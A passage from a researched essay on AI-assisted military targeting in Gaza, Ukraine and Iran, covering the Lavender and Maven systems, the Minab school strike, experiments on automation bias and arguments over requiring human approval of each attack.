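Other laboratories accepted the Pentagon's broader formula. xAI reportedly agreed to it for classified work. OpenAI announced at the end of February 2026 that it had accepted use for all lawful purposes, and it published some of the conditions. One condition bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the agreement ties the Pentagon to the policies in force when the two sides signed it, so a later revision of Directive 3000.09 would not loosen the limit. But the 2023 directive does not require a person to approve each attack, so the condition is narrower than it first appears.

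Anthropic's terms were stricter than the government's rules about autonomous weapons, but similar in how far they let AI help a person choose targets. The company insisted that humans make the final decision to use force, but it did not ask the Pentagon to bar Claude from analysing intelligence or proposing targets to a person. American forces used the model in operations against Iran.

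## AI-supported targeting in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Israel, Ukraine and the United States have all fought recent wars with software that helps find or propose targets, and all three say that people approve the attacks. None regularly publishes how often its officers reject a proposed target. Outsiders know about the approval process mostly from soldiers and officials who spoke anonymously. Their information about the speed of targeting comes mostly from commanders and companies that are proud of it.

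### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Gospel, called Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings for the Israeli military to attack. According to The Conversation, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine reported in 2023 that Gospel generates targets "almost automatically", and a former intelligence officer described it as "a mass assassination factory".

The Israeli military wrote on its website in November 2023 that Gospel gives a recommendation to a human researcher, and that the goal was for the program and the researcher to agree completely. Complete agreement could mean that the program had become very good, or that the researchers had stopped questioning it. Aviv Kochavi, who led the military until January 2023, told an Israeli newspaper that analysts used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system found 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021. He said the military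 attacked about half of them, but did not explain whether officers rejected the other half or ran out of time.

The Lavender program proposes people as targets. The main account of it, Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had first-hand experience of AI targeting in the war. By their account, the program used mass surveillance of Gaza's residents to score nearly all of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. A third program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when a marked person returned home, often to his family.

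Intelligence staff first checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and judged about 90 per cent of them correct. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the program had chosen someone. One of Abraham's sources reported spending about "20 seconds" on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

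A check like that can reveal that the program has marked a woman by mistake, but not that it has marked a civil servant whose phone habits resemble a militant's or a man who carries a phone that a militant used to own. If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could have reviewed all 37,000 in about 206 hours.

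The army also accepted more civilian deaths. According to Nordot's summary of the officers' accounts, the army would risk killing 15 or 20 civilians to hit a low-ranking Hamas member, and as many as 100 to hit a commander.

The Israeli military denied much of this in a statement to the *Guardian*. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces could attack, and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The two sides disagree less about the software than they seem to, because a database that combines sources can also produce a ranking, but they contradict each other on whether analysts had to look at the evidence.

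Later reporting supports part of the officers' account. The *New York Times* found in December 2024 that an order issued on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. The military acknowledged that it had changed its rules of engagement but said that its forces followed the law. The higher tolerance for civilian deaths is therefore fairly well established. The claims of 20-second reviews and a 10 per cent error rate still rest on anonymous testimony, and no outside body has counted how many people Israel killed on Lavender's recommendation.

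Some officers did look further. One told the Associated Press in 2025 that he had found a spreadsheet attached to several people's profiles as evidence against them. It was titled "finals" in Arabic and listed about a thousand students due to sit an exam. He caught the mistake by reading the file, which Abraham's sources said nobody was required to do.

### Shorter decisions in Ukraine

Ukraine's tools have mostly shortened the time between seeing a target and firing at it. An early one, GIS Arta, took in sightings from drones and scouts and proposed which gun should fire. *The Times* of London reported in 2022 that GIS Arta had cut the process from 20 minutes to one. The system needed little AI, since much of the delay came from passing messages between units. Ukrainian developers later added computer vision that marks vehicles in drone video, and commanders still decide which to attack.

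AI also guides some of the drones. Russian jamming often cuts the radio link as a drone nears its target, so the operator chooses a vehicle on the screen and the drone steers itself the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar, who studies Ukrainian technology at CSIS, wrote in 2025 that this guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Under the American directive, such a drone would be semi-autonomous.

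*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that, according to Ukrainian drone companies, an operator keeps the final decision to strike. That is credible for drones of this kind, since the operator is watching the target when he chooses it. But he now decides a little earlier, and if a family walks up to the vehicle after jamming has cut the link, he may have no way to call the drone off.

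The American officers in Wiesbaden used an earlier version of the Pentagon's Maven software. It was faster than human analysts but less accurate. Livingstone cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. The software has changed a great deal since then, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer comparison.

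No public record shows how long Ukrainian commanders usually take to approve a strike or how often they refuse one. The published figures come mainly from a government that needs foreign support and companies that want customers, and both have more reason to report successes than mistakes.

### The Maven Smart System in Iran

Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to find militants' hideouts in drone video. In February 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Its chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said Maven's algorithms had helped identify them. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, says this was the first time the US military had publicly made such a statement about individual strikes.

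By the time the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Palantir had turned Maven into a platform that supports most of the targeting cycle. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, and other published accounts describe roughly this sequence:

1. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data on one map. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* puts the number of inputs at more than 150.
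2. The software marks possible targets, and a user moves the promising ones into a queue for commanders to consider.
3. Users can ask for a list of one type of target, such as missile batteries, and have the system rank its entries by importance.
4. Maven proposes which unit should attack, from what direction and with which weapon.
5. A commander selects the target and the forces to attack it by clicking on a screen.
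6. After the strike, the system reviews damage reports and drafts new target lists within minutes.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff had previously needed eight or nine separate systems for this work. Moving information between them by hand was slow, but it gave several people a reason to look at each target.

According to The Decoder, the *Guardian* reported that the platform also uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. If that is accurate, a military lawyer who starts from the software's conclusion provides a weaker check than one who forms a view first.

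Developers added Anthropic's Claude to Maven in late 2024. Journalists disagree about what Claude did in Iran. People familiar with the operations told Lyngaas (*The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*) that tools such as Claude sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders. The *Washington Post* reported that the combined system suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them. But *The New York Times* (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets", and *Defense One* (2026) objected to accounts that treated one component of Maven as the whole system.

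These reports are compatible if Claude summarised and ranked entries that analysts or other parts of Maven had created. Even that would give it some influence, since a commander in a hurry starts at the top of the list. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* probably confuses the number of targets the military hit with the number Claude proposed when it reports that Claude itself suggested about a thousand on the first day.

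American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. They had struck about 5,500 targets by 11 March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and the White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. General Michael Kurilla, who led Central Command until 2025, said the command had built a system that could attack more than a thousand targets every 24 hours, "with the capacity to do even more".

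Admiral Brad Cooper, Kurilla's successor, said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that "AI is not making lethal decisions." Nobody has produced evidence that Maven launched an attack without a person's approval, so both statements may well be true, but they don't establish how closely anyone looked at each target. Officials told Bloomberg that planners had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets in a matter of days. A single board working for three days without a break would have had a little over four minutes per target. Several teams presumably worked in parallel, but the Pentagon has not released the review times.

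### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while classes were under way. Just Security describes three hits. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, and the second missile struck that room. Bloomberg's sources counted two Tomahawk missiles.

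The death toll is uncertain. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. But in October, according to Tehran Times' *Iran to pursue legal case over US strike on Minab school*, an Iranian deputy foreign minister gave 168 as the total, including parents and teachers. The state media figure may therefore have counted some adults twice. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that Amnesty International counted 156 dead, 120 of them children. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Early reports in American newspapers gave at least 175.

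The school stood on land that had once belonged to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. By 2016, satellite images showed a fence between the two and a separate entrance. Images from 2018 showed bright paint and a football field. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database, built in the 1980s, still relies heavily on manual updates and continued to list the building as a military site. The school had its own website, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

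The US military missed several chances to correct the error. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the databases carried warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of his sources said senior commanders set the warnings aside for "expediency", and that this directly contributed to the strike. Aydogan (2026) reports in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* that analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites largely unverified. It is unclear whether anyone asked the intelligence agencies to vet the target. Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site.

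The Pentagon announced an investigation in March and gave it to a general from outside Central Command, who reportedly submitted his findings in April. In July Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had not directly accepted blame or released the findings. By mid-October Hegseth's advisers were planning to hold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon maintained that the investigation was still going on. The House defence bill would require the report within 30 days of its completion. This gives the Pentagon a reason not to call it complete, much as the War Powers Resolution gave presidents a reason not to report.

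A UN-backed fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which received the mission's report, as having "accomplished nothing for human rights".

Accounts of AI's role in the strike have changed. In March officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same conclusion from interviews with former officers and people familiar with the campaign. The compound had probably been on a list that Central Command had compiled over decades, so nobody needed AI to find it. In September, however, Bloomberg reported that investigators counted overreliance on AI among the causes. Some Central Command staff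 had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

The March and September accounts can both be right. All the detailed accounts trace the wrong label to a record that people had failed to maintain. Maven reportedly helped organise and rank targets drawn from such records, but public evidence does not establish whether it ranked the school. No available evidence shows that Claude or any other model chose it. The more serious allegation is that officers checked less carefully because they thought the software was checking for them. Anonymous officials familiar with the investigation support this allegation, but it remains plausible and unproven until the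 Pentagon publishes its findings.

### How recommendations became decisions

| | Gaza | Ukraine | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What went in** | Surveillance of residents, intelligence on buildings | Drone video, scouts' reports | More than 150 data inputs |
| **What came out** | Scored people, proposed buildings | Marked vehicles, a gun to fire, guidance to a chosen target | Ranked targets with units and weapons |
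| **Who approved** | Officers with broad permission to adopt the lists | Commanders and drone operators | Commanders, after review by staff and lawyers |
| **Reported time** | About 20 seconds per person | Sighting to firing in about a minute with one tool | More than 1,000 targets in days, time for each unknown |
| **Quality of evidence** | Six officers, whom the military contradicts | Mostly government and company claims | Public demonstrations, anonymous officials |

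A person formally approved attacks in all three wars. The software's recommendation came closest to determining that decision in Gaza, if Abraham's sources are right, and in the opening days against Iran. In both cases commanders wanted more targets than their staffs could examine properly. Kurilla recalled that in Afghanistan the work of gathering and analysing data had partly limited the number of strikes. Software removes much of that limit, which leaves human review as the slowest step. In 2021 the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit wrote under a pen name about a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets, and an officer who sees approval that way will want to spend less time on it.

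The demand for speed came from people. Abraham's sources said their superiors kept pressing them for more targets, and such pressure works much like an unwritten quota. In Washington, according to Bloomberg's sources, negotiations collapsed shortly before the attack, and the order for an overwhelming first strike left little time to finalise the target list. Maven made the order feasible. With fewer processed targets, planners might have had to attack fewer of them on the first day or start later.

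Approval in batches weakened individual decisions more than haste did. Once the Israeli army had accepted Lavender based on one sample, its officers could treat each name as already approved in principle. This resembles the kind of general, advance decision that Blanchard and Bruun associate with autonomous weapons, even though an officer handled every name. Something similar may have happened in Iran, where commanders reportedly went ahead despite warnings that applied to many old records.

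Commanders can also change what a recommendation means by moving a threshold. Lavender gave people scores, and someone had to decide how high a score made a person a target. Abraham's sources said that this threshold changed, and that the number of suspects changed with it. An officer who saw only a name on the list could not tell whether it would have been there a week earlier. The higher tolerance for civilian deaths removed a reason to refuse a target whom the officer believed to be genuine. The software did not make either choice, but it applied a few permissive decisions to thousands of people.

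*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, reports that intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders all handled the target, and that confidence in its military label stayed high throughout. They had little reason to doubt the label, because the facts that contradicted it were in an unconnected tool and on the public internet. A paper filing system could cause the same failure, but AI adds to the danger when each reviewer assumes that a platform with so many inputs must already have compared them. Officers should recheck an old target using satellite imagery from an agency that, Völkerrechtsblog notes, also works with Maven, so even a second opinion may pass through the same platform.

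Ukrainian drone operators avoid part of this problem because they see the target live when they choose it. They may have only seconds, but they can question the target based on what they see. The staff who reviewed the Minab site had more time but worse evidence. Field reports cannot show how often reviewers would have refused approval with more time, which is why experiments on human approval matter.

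### Claims that the tools improve checking

Albergotti argues that AI might have saved the school. Computer vision can compare old and new satellite images in fine detail, and a simple internet search would have found the school. Reviewers could have requested such a comparison if they had noticed an anomaly, though nobody has confirmed whether they did. This is a good argument for running the comparison automatically on every target, since a reviewer who believes an old label has no reason to request it.

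Palantir has since given Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for anything that would disqualify it, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already found some anomalies. That is promising, but the claim comes from a single unnamed source and includes no figures for how many errors the functions miss or how many false alarms they raise.

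Better accuracy can also spare civilians, since a drone that steers itself into the chosen vehicle is less likely to hit the house beside it. But the number of strikes also matters. Suppose a force attacks 100 targets a day and picks the wrong one 2 per cent of the time, making two mistakes a day. If AI halves the error rate but lets the force attack 1,000 targets a day, it makes ten. Nobody has shown for Iran or Gaza that more strikes save lives by ending a war sooner, though commanders may argue that they do.

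The effectiveness of the new checks in Maven also depends on what officers must do when a check flags a problem. In February, the Pentagon's databases already carried warnings that many records were old, but commanders were free to approve the targets anyway. An alert about a school would be more effective if Maven blocked approval of the target until a named person had looked at a current image and recorded why the strike should go ahead.

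## Whether human approval catches the machine's errors

An officer reviewing a proposed target may accept a wrong recommendation because he trusts the software too much (automation bias), or reject a correct one because it came from software (algorithm aversion). Experimenters can measure how often each happens because they choose which recommendations are wrong.

### Cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 people from nine countries who were no older than 25 and had attended university. Each participant used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five untimed practice rounds, they had ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden.

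In most rounds, after the participant answered, a "team member" described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst recommended an answer, and the participant could keep or change the original one. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture could reveal the right answer, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages appear to be shares of all the easier rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the rate was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, according to the researchers' statistical model. These figures leave out people who had already made the same mistake as the AI.

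The researchers think West Point's teaching on AI may explain the difference, but concede they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing between two answers. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. However, the cadets took the test in 2025 and the public in 2022, and an adjustment cannot remove every difference between cadets and the public.

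Both groups seemed to reject correct advice much more often, in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure probably exaggerates their aversion. Kahn and colleagues say it covers rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but their 516 cadet trials are about as many as one would expect if they had counted every easy round with AI advice. If so, many of the people who "rejected" the AI had simply kept an answer that was right from the start. The result on automation bias is sounder than the claim that aversion is more common.

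The civilians came from a larger experiment with 9,000 adults, which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. People who knew least about AI changed their answers after its advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people with some background in AI and 16 per cent among those with the most. The figure for the most knowledgeable group is uncertain because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. A changed answer could also be an improvement rather than a mistake.

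Horowitz and Kahn assumed that the public could stand in for the junior personnel who identify aircraft. The cadets' lower error rate counts against that assumption, so surveys of the public may not reliably show how often soldiers would defer to the machine.

### Simulated strikes

People deferred to the AI far more often when they could not check the evidence again. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked 135 university students and then 423 American adults online to play someone directing an armed drone. Participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried.

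In each trial, students and an online group made an identification, heard a robot's opinion, and could then change their minds before deciding whether to fire. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, but not that its opinions were random. When it disagreed, the students reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time and the online group 67 per cent. The students were initially right in 72 per cent of trials, but in only 54 per cent after the robot disagreed. The online group's accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent.

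Calling all of this overtrust is a little harsh, because a participant who had a shaky memory and didn't know how earlier rounds had turned out had some reason to listen to a partner that claimed to process images. But officers are often in the same position, since they may never learn whether a bombed warehouse held rockets.

Participants in the aircraft test could compare the picture with a guide, but Holbrook's participants had only their memories. That difference probably explains much of the gap between the results, though the experiments also differed in their participants and how they counted errors.

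By contrast, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a targeting system in military use. Its abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The Australian Army Research Centre, which ran realistic simulations of decisions to use lethal force, also warned against assuming that people will always give an AI tool's data some weight.

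Holbrook's participants showed a milder version of the same caution. They were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. Reluctance to kill may therefore protect against some of the worst errors, if commanders do not override it.

The Israeli findings seem to conflict with reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza, and Kahn and colleagues think the reports were probably wrong. But both could be true, because a soldier who distrusts software in an experiment may still approve its targets when the army has already accepted the list and a superior wants more names.

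### Two errors by missile crews

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter in separate accidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment for distinguishing friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They also blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

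A Patriot crew can have full authority to hold fire and still find it hard to use that authority. If the screen shows a missile coming towards the battery, everyone there could die while the crew waits for more information. The object is usually too far away to see, so the crew must judge the system's label largely from the system's own data.

The crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake in July 1988, when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that identification with a wrong one. Teaching crews to trust their equipment less might have saved the airmen in 2003, but it would not have prevented this error.

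### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a program nominates 200 targets in a day and 10 per cent of them, or 20, are wrong. Reviewers who catch 30 per cent of the errors would let 14 wrong targets through, while reviewers who catch 80 per cent would let 4 through. Israeli officers reported a similar error rate for Lavender, although *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* treats that figure as an operator's claim that nobody has validated.

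If the commander halves the review time for each case, the effect depends on how reviewers use their time. A simple assumption is that each minute gives them the same chance of noticing an error they have missed so far. The share of errors they miss after the cut is then the square root of the share they missed before. It rises from 20% to about 45% for the better reviewers and from 70% to about 84% for the weaker ones.

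| Reviewers | Wrong targets approved at full time | Wrong targets approved at half time |
|---|---|---|
| Catch 30 per cent of errors at full time | 14 | about 17 |
| Catch 80 per cent of errors at full time | 4 | about 9 |

In practice, cutting review time can eliminate a check entirely. If finding a recent satellite image takes three minutes, reducing the limit from four minutes to two rules out that check. The shorter limit would not affect reviewers who only ever glanced at the score, so the better reviewers might then do no better than the weaker ones.

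The commander may also use the time saved to process 400 targets instead of 200. On the same assumption, the better reviewers now face 40 errors and let about 18 through, up from 4, without working any longer. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) distinguishes between software's influence on how people respond to recommendations and its expansion of the scale and speed of attacks. In this example, each effect roughly doubles the number of wrong targets approved.

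Reviewers could catch all 20 errors by rejecting all 200 targets, so a catch rate means little without the number of correct nominations they reject. If the better reviewers reject 10 per cent of the 180 correct nominations, they lose 18 real targets while stopping 16 wrong ones. That may be worthwhile, since a wrong strike can kill a family and the staff can reconsider a rejected target the next day. But a rocket launcher left alone may fire that night. Where the correct advice is to hold fire, as it was on the *Vincennes*, rejecting it can kill people directly.

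A more accurate program might not reduce the number of wrong targets that reviewers approve. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who reported that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a program's error rate fell from 10 to 5 per cent across 200 proposed targets, but reviewers relaxed and caught only half the errors instead of 80 per cent, they would approve 5 wrong targets instead of 4.

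### When the reviewer sees only the machine's evidence

More time helps only if the reviewer has evidence that could reveal the error. Suppose 15 of the 20 errors occur because a vision model mistakes objects such as irrigation pipes for rocket tubes, and the file for each target repeats the model's label. The other 5 are visible in the file, for instance because the grid reference falls on a clinic. A reviewer who has only the file can catch at most those 5, whether he spends ninety seconds or an hour on each case. To catch more, he needs evidence that doesn't come from the model.

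A second reviewer may not help. One reviewer who catches 30 per cent of 20 wrong targets lets 14 pass. A second who independently catches errors at the same rate would reduce that to about 10, but the number stays at 14 if both read the same file and notice the same 6 errors.

The extra approval can still make everyone more confident. In both of Holbrook's experiments, participants who kept their answers after the robot agreed with them became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, even though its agreement was random. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) similarly warns that confirming evidence raises people's confidence without bringing them closer to the truth.

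People also adopt answers from an AI that nobody would have reached alone. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), participants used scanning results to pick out a terrorist from several people. Nobody who worked unaided chose person C, but 35 per cent of those told that an AI had chosen C did so too, explaining that they trusted it. One wrote that "artificial intelligence does not lie". The participants were not officers, but the scanning results were the kind of evidence that gives a reviewer little basis for disputing an AI's answer.

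### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force tested AI planning tools in three 2025 trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). It said that in the first trial, the tools made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made.

In the second trial, the tools proposed ways to strike a given set of targets with a given set of aircraft and weapons. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that human staff took about 16 minutes to write three plans, while the software wrote ten in roughly eight seconds. But some of the software's plans would not have worked, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The errors were subtle, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather, and a tired officer could easily miss them. The official account from Air University, the Air Force's education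 centre, described the software's accuracy as on par with human performance. It also mentioned a case where one adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent.

The third trial's results seemed much better. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force article by Henley, reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of people's plans. People took about 19 minutes, and the software took less than one.

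These figures need some caution, partly because the 97 per cent is the best tool's score, not the average for the seven teams' tools. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Air Force training does not typically cover the scenario the people worked on. This may help to explain their low score. Weather was the source of the general's example in the second trial, but the simulation could not fully model it, so organisers added it by hand as events such as airfield closures. The Air Force does not appear to have published the number of people tested, the scoring rules or a paper that outsiders could check.

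The trials support the claim that software can produce plans quickly, and the third suggests that some of those plans can be better than a hurried human's. But the published figures do not show how many bad plans the operators noticed. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third trial, said she was sceptical at first but came to trust the tools as a starting point, although some of their plans were only "about 80% solutions". Her trust was reasonable if she could find and fix what was wrong with those plans, but nobody reported whether operators could generally do this.

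Errors are harder to catch when a tool produces many solutions. In the second trial, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Even if 97 per cent of 6,000 solutions were sound, 180 would not be. No staff could read all 6,000, so another program would have to select which ones an officer sees.

Language models designed to advise pilots have had even less testing of this kind. In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026), Brazilian fighter pilots rated a model's answers to five questions from a published air combat manual. They gave mostly high scores, but the researchers call the results exploratory. The pilots judged whether the answers were good and fast enough, which doesn't show whether they would notice a convincing wrong one.

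### What the tested remedies achieved

Some evidence suggests that training helps people reject wrong advice, mainly that the cadets followed it less often. But the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, so the effect of its AI courses remains uncertain. A fair test would be to train a randomly chosen half of a group of officers and give all of them the same mix of good and bad recommendations.

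Experimenters have also varied what they tell people about the adviser. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when told it had undergone extensive testing, and 4.6 per cent when told it was still being tested. The comparable civilians hardly reacted to the difference. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of good judgment, and in ordinary life it would be. But the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the cadets were relying on a claim they had no way to verify. An officer told by a supplier that a program is highly accurate is in much the same position.

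In Holbrook's experiments, participants followed the robot in most disagreements even after it gave them a general warning that it was fallible. None of these experiments tested the more useful kind of warning, an honest estimate of how uncertain the program is about a particular warehouse.

In *Black Box Warfare*, explanations made the Israeli personnel less averse to the software and encouraged them to evaluate its recommendations more thoughtfully. But greater acceptance saves lives only if people accept the right recommendations. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. It also found that the most effective designs push people to think critically and verify the output independently. That supports giving reviewers separate evidence, but none of the military experiments described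 here compared reviewers who had such evidence with reviewers who didn't.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's advice, or showing it only when they ask. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that such measures reduced overtrust, but their participants were planning healthy meals. Holbrook's own results suggest the idea has limits, because all the participants had to commit to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still gave way when it disagreed. A pause is more likely to help if the reviewer has something to examine during it. Nadibaidze argues in *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making* that analysts and operators need both time and space to deliberate.

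Laboratory tasks leave out much of what makes review difficult in war. Participants usually choose between two answers, with no superior pressing for targets and nobody's life at stake. They also work alone, whereas in war analysts and lawyers might correct them. In Holbrook's experiments, half the advice contradicted the participant at random. A deployed program may be right for weeks before it makes a serious error, and Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that this would make people less watchful. Realistic tests tend to be small. One described by PsyPost put thirteen fighter pilots in an immersive cockpit simulator with unreliable drones.

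The aircraft experiments also did not test whether people fail to act because the software gave no warning, a mistake that matters in targeting. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Some staff reportedly made this mistake before the Minab strike, when they expected Maven to flag old intelligence. An armed force could test for it by hiding known errors in the target lists it uses for exercises, including some the software does not flag, and counting how many its reviewers find.

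## Arguments for and against a human decision on every attack

Catching a program's mistakes is only one purpose of human approval, so a government might require it for every attack even though busy reviewers miss some mistakes. Supporters also say that the law demands human approval, that it keeps someone answerable, and that the people an army kills are entitled to it. Opponents say that people make terrible mistakes too, that some attacks leave no time for approval, and that commanders can exercise judgment in advance, as American policy already allows. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* calls the debate "overwhelmingly normative rather than empirical", which is fair, although several arguments rest on factual claims that armed forces could test.

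### Legal duties belong to people

The legal argument begins with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, which require judgments about particular circumstances. Its supporters hold that only a person can make these judgments, and that the person must make them for each attack. If both claims are right, an attack is lawful only if a person has considered it beforehand.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks, argues that the law presupposes a decision-maker who has the training, information, time and procedures to exercise judgment. Proportionality is the clearest example. There is no common unit for weighing a family's lives against the destruction of a rocket store, so the law relies on what a reasonable commander would decide. Dorsey's *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025) warns that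 decision-support software may reduce that decision to a computation. Armed forces had moved in this direction before AI by adopting a "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which an attack needs more senior approval. With a cutoff of ten, an attack expected to kill nine civilians to destroy one truck would not need that approval, but it could still be unlawful.

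A programmer could give a machine a rule for weighing civilian deaths against military advantage. The programmer would then be making the judgment, months earlier and without knowing anything about the attack.

Opponents of requiring a human decision on every attack have a stronger argument about when people must decide. No treaty requires a person to consider targets one at a time or in the final minutes before an attack. An engineer can design a drone to attack only armoured vehicles, lawyers can write its rules of engagement, and a commander can confine it to an uninhabited stretch of desert for twenty minutes. Opponents argue that people have then made every judgment the law requires before the drone takes off.

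A commander can judge an attack in advance only as well as he can predict the conditions in which it will happen. If he sends a drone to attack tanks in a desert, he can be fairly sure who will be there for the next twenty minutes. If he sends it over a town for two days, families may shelter beside the tanks, or a crew may climb out and surrender. Human Rights Watch argues that attackers must be able to foresee, with sufficient confidence, how a system will perform in the circumstances of its use. The law therefore seems to allow judgment in advance where little is likely to change, and to require a later decision as the area, the duration and the number of civilians grow. This would rule out many autonomous attacks without requiring a human decision on every attack.

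### Someone must be answerable

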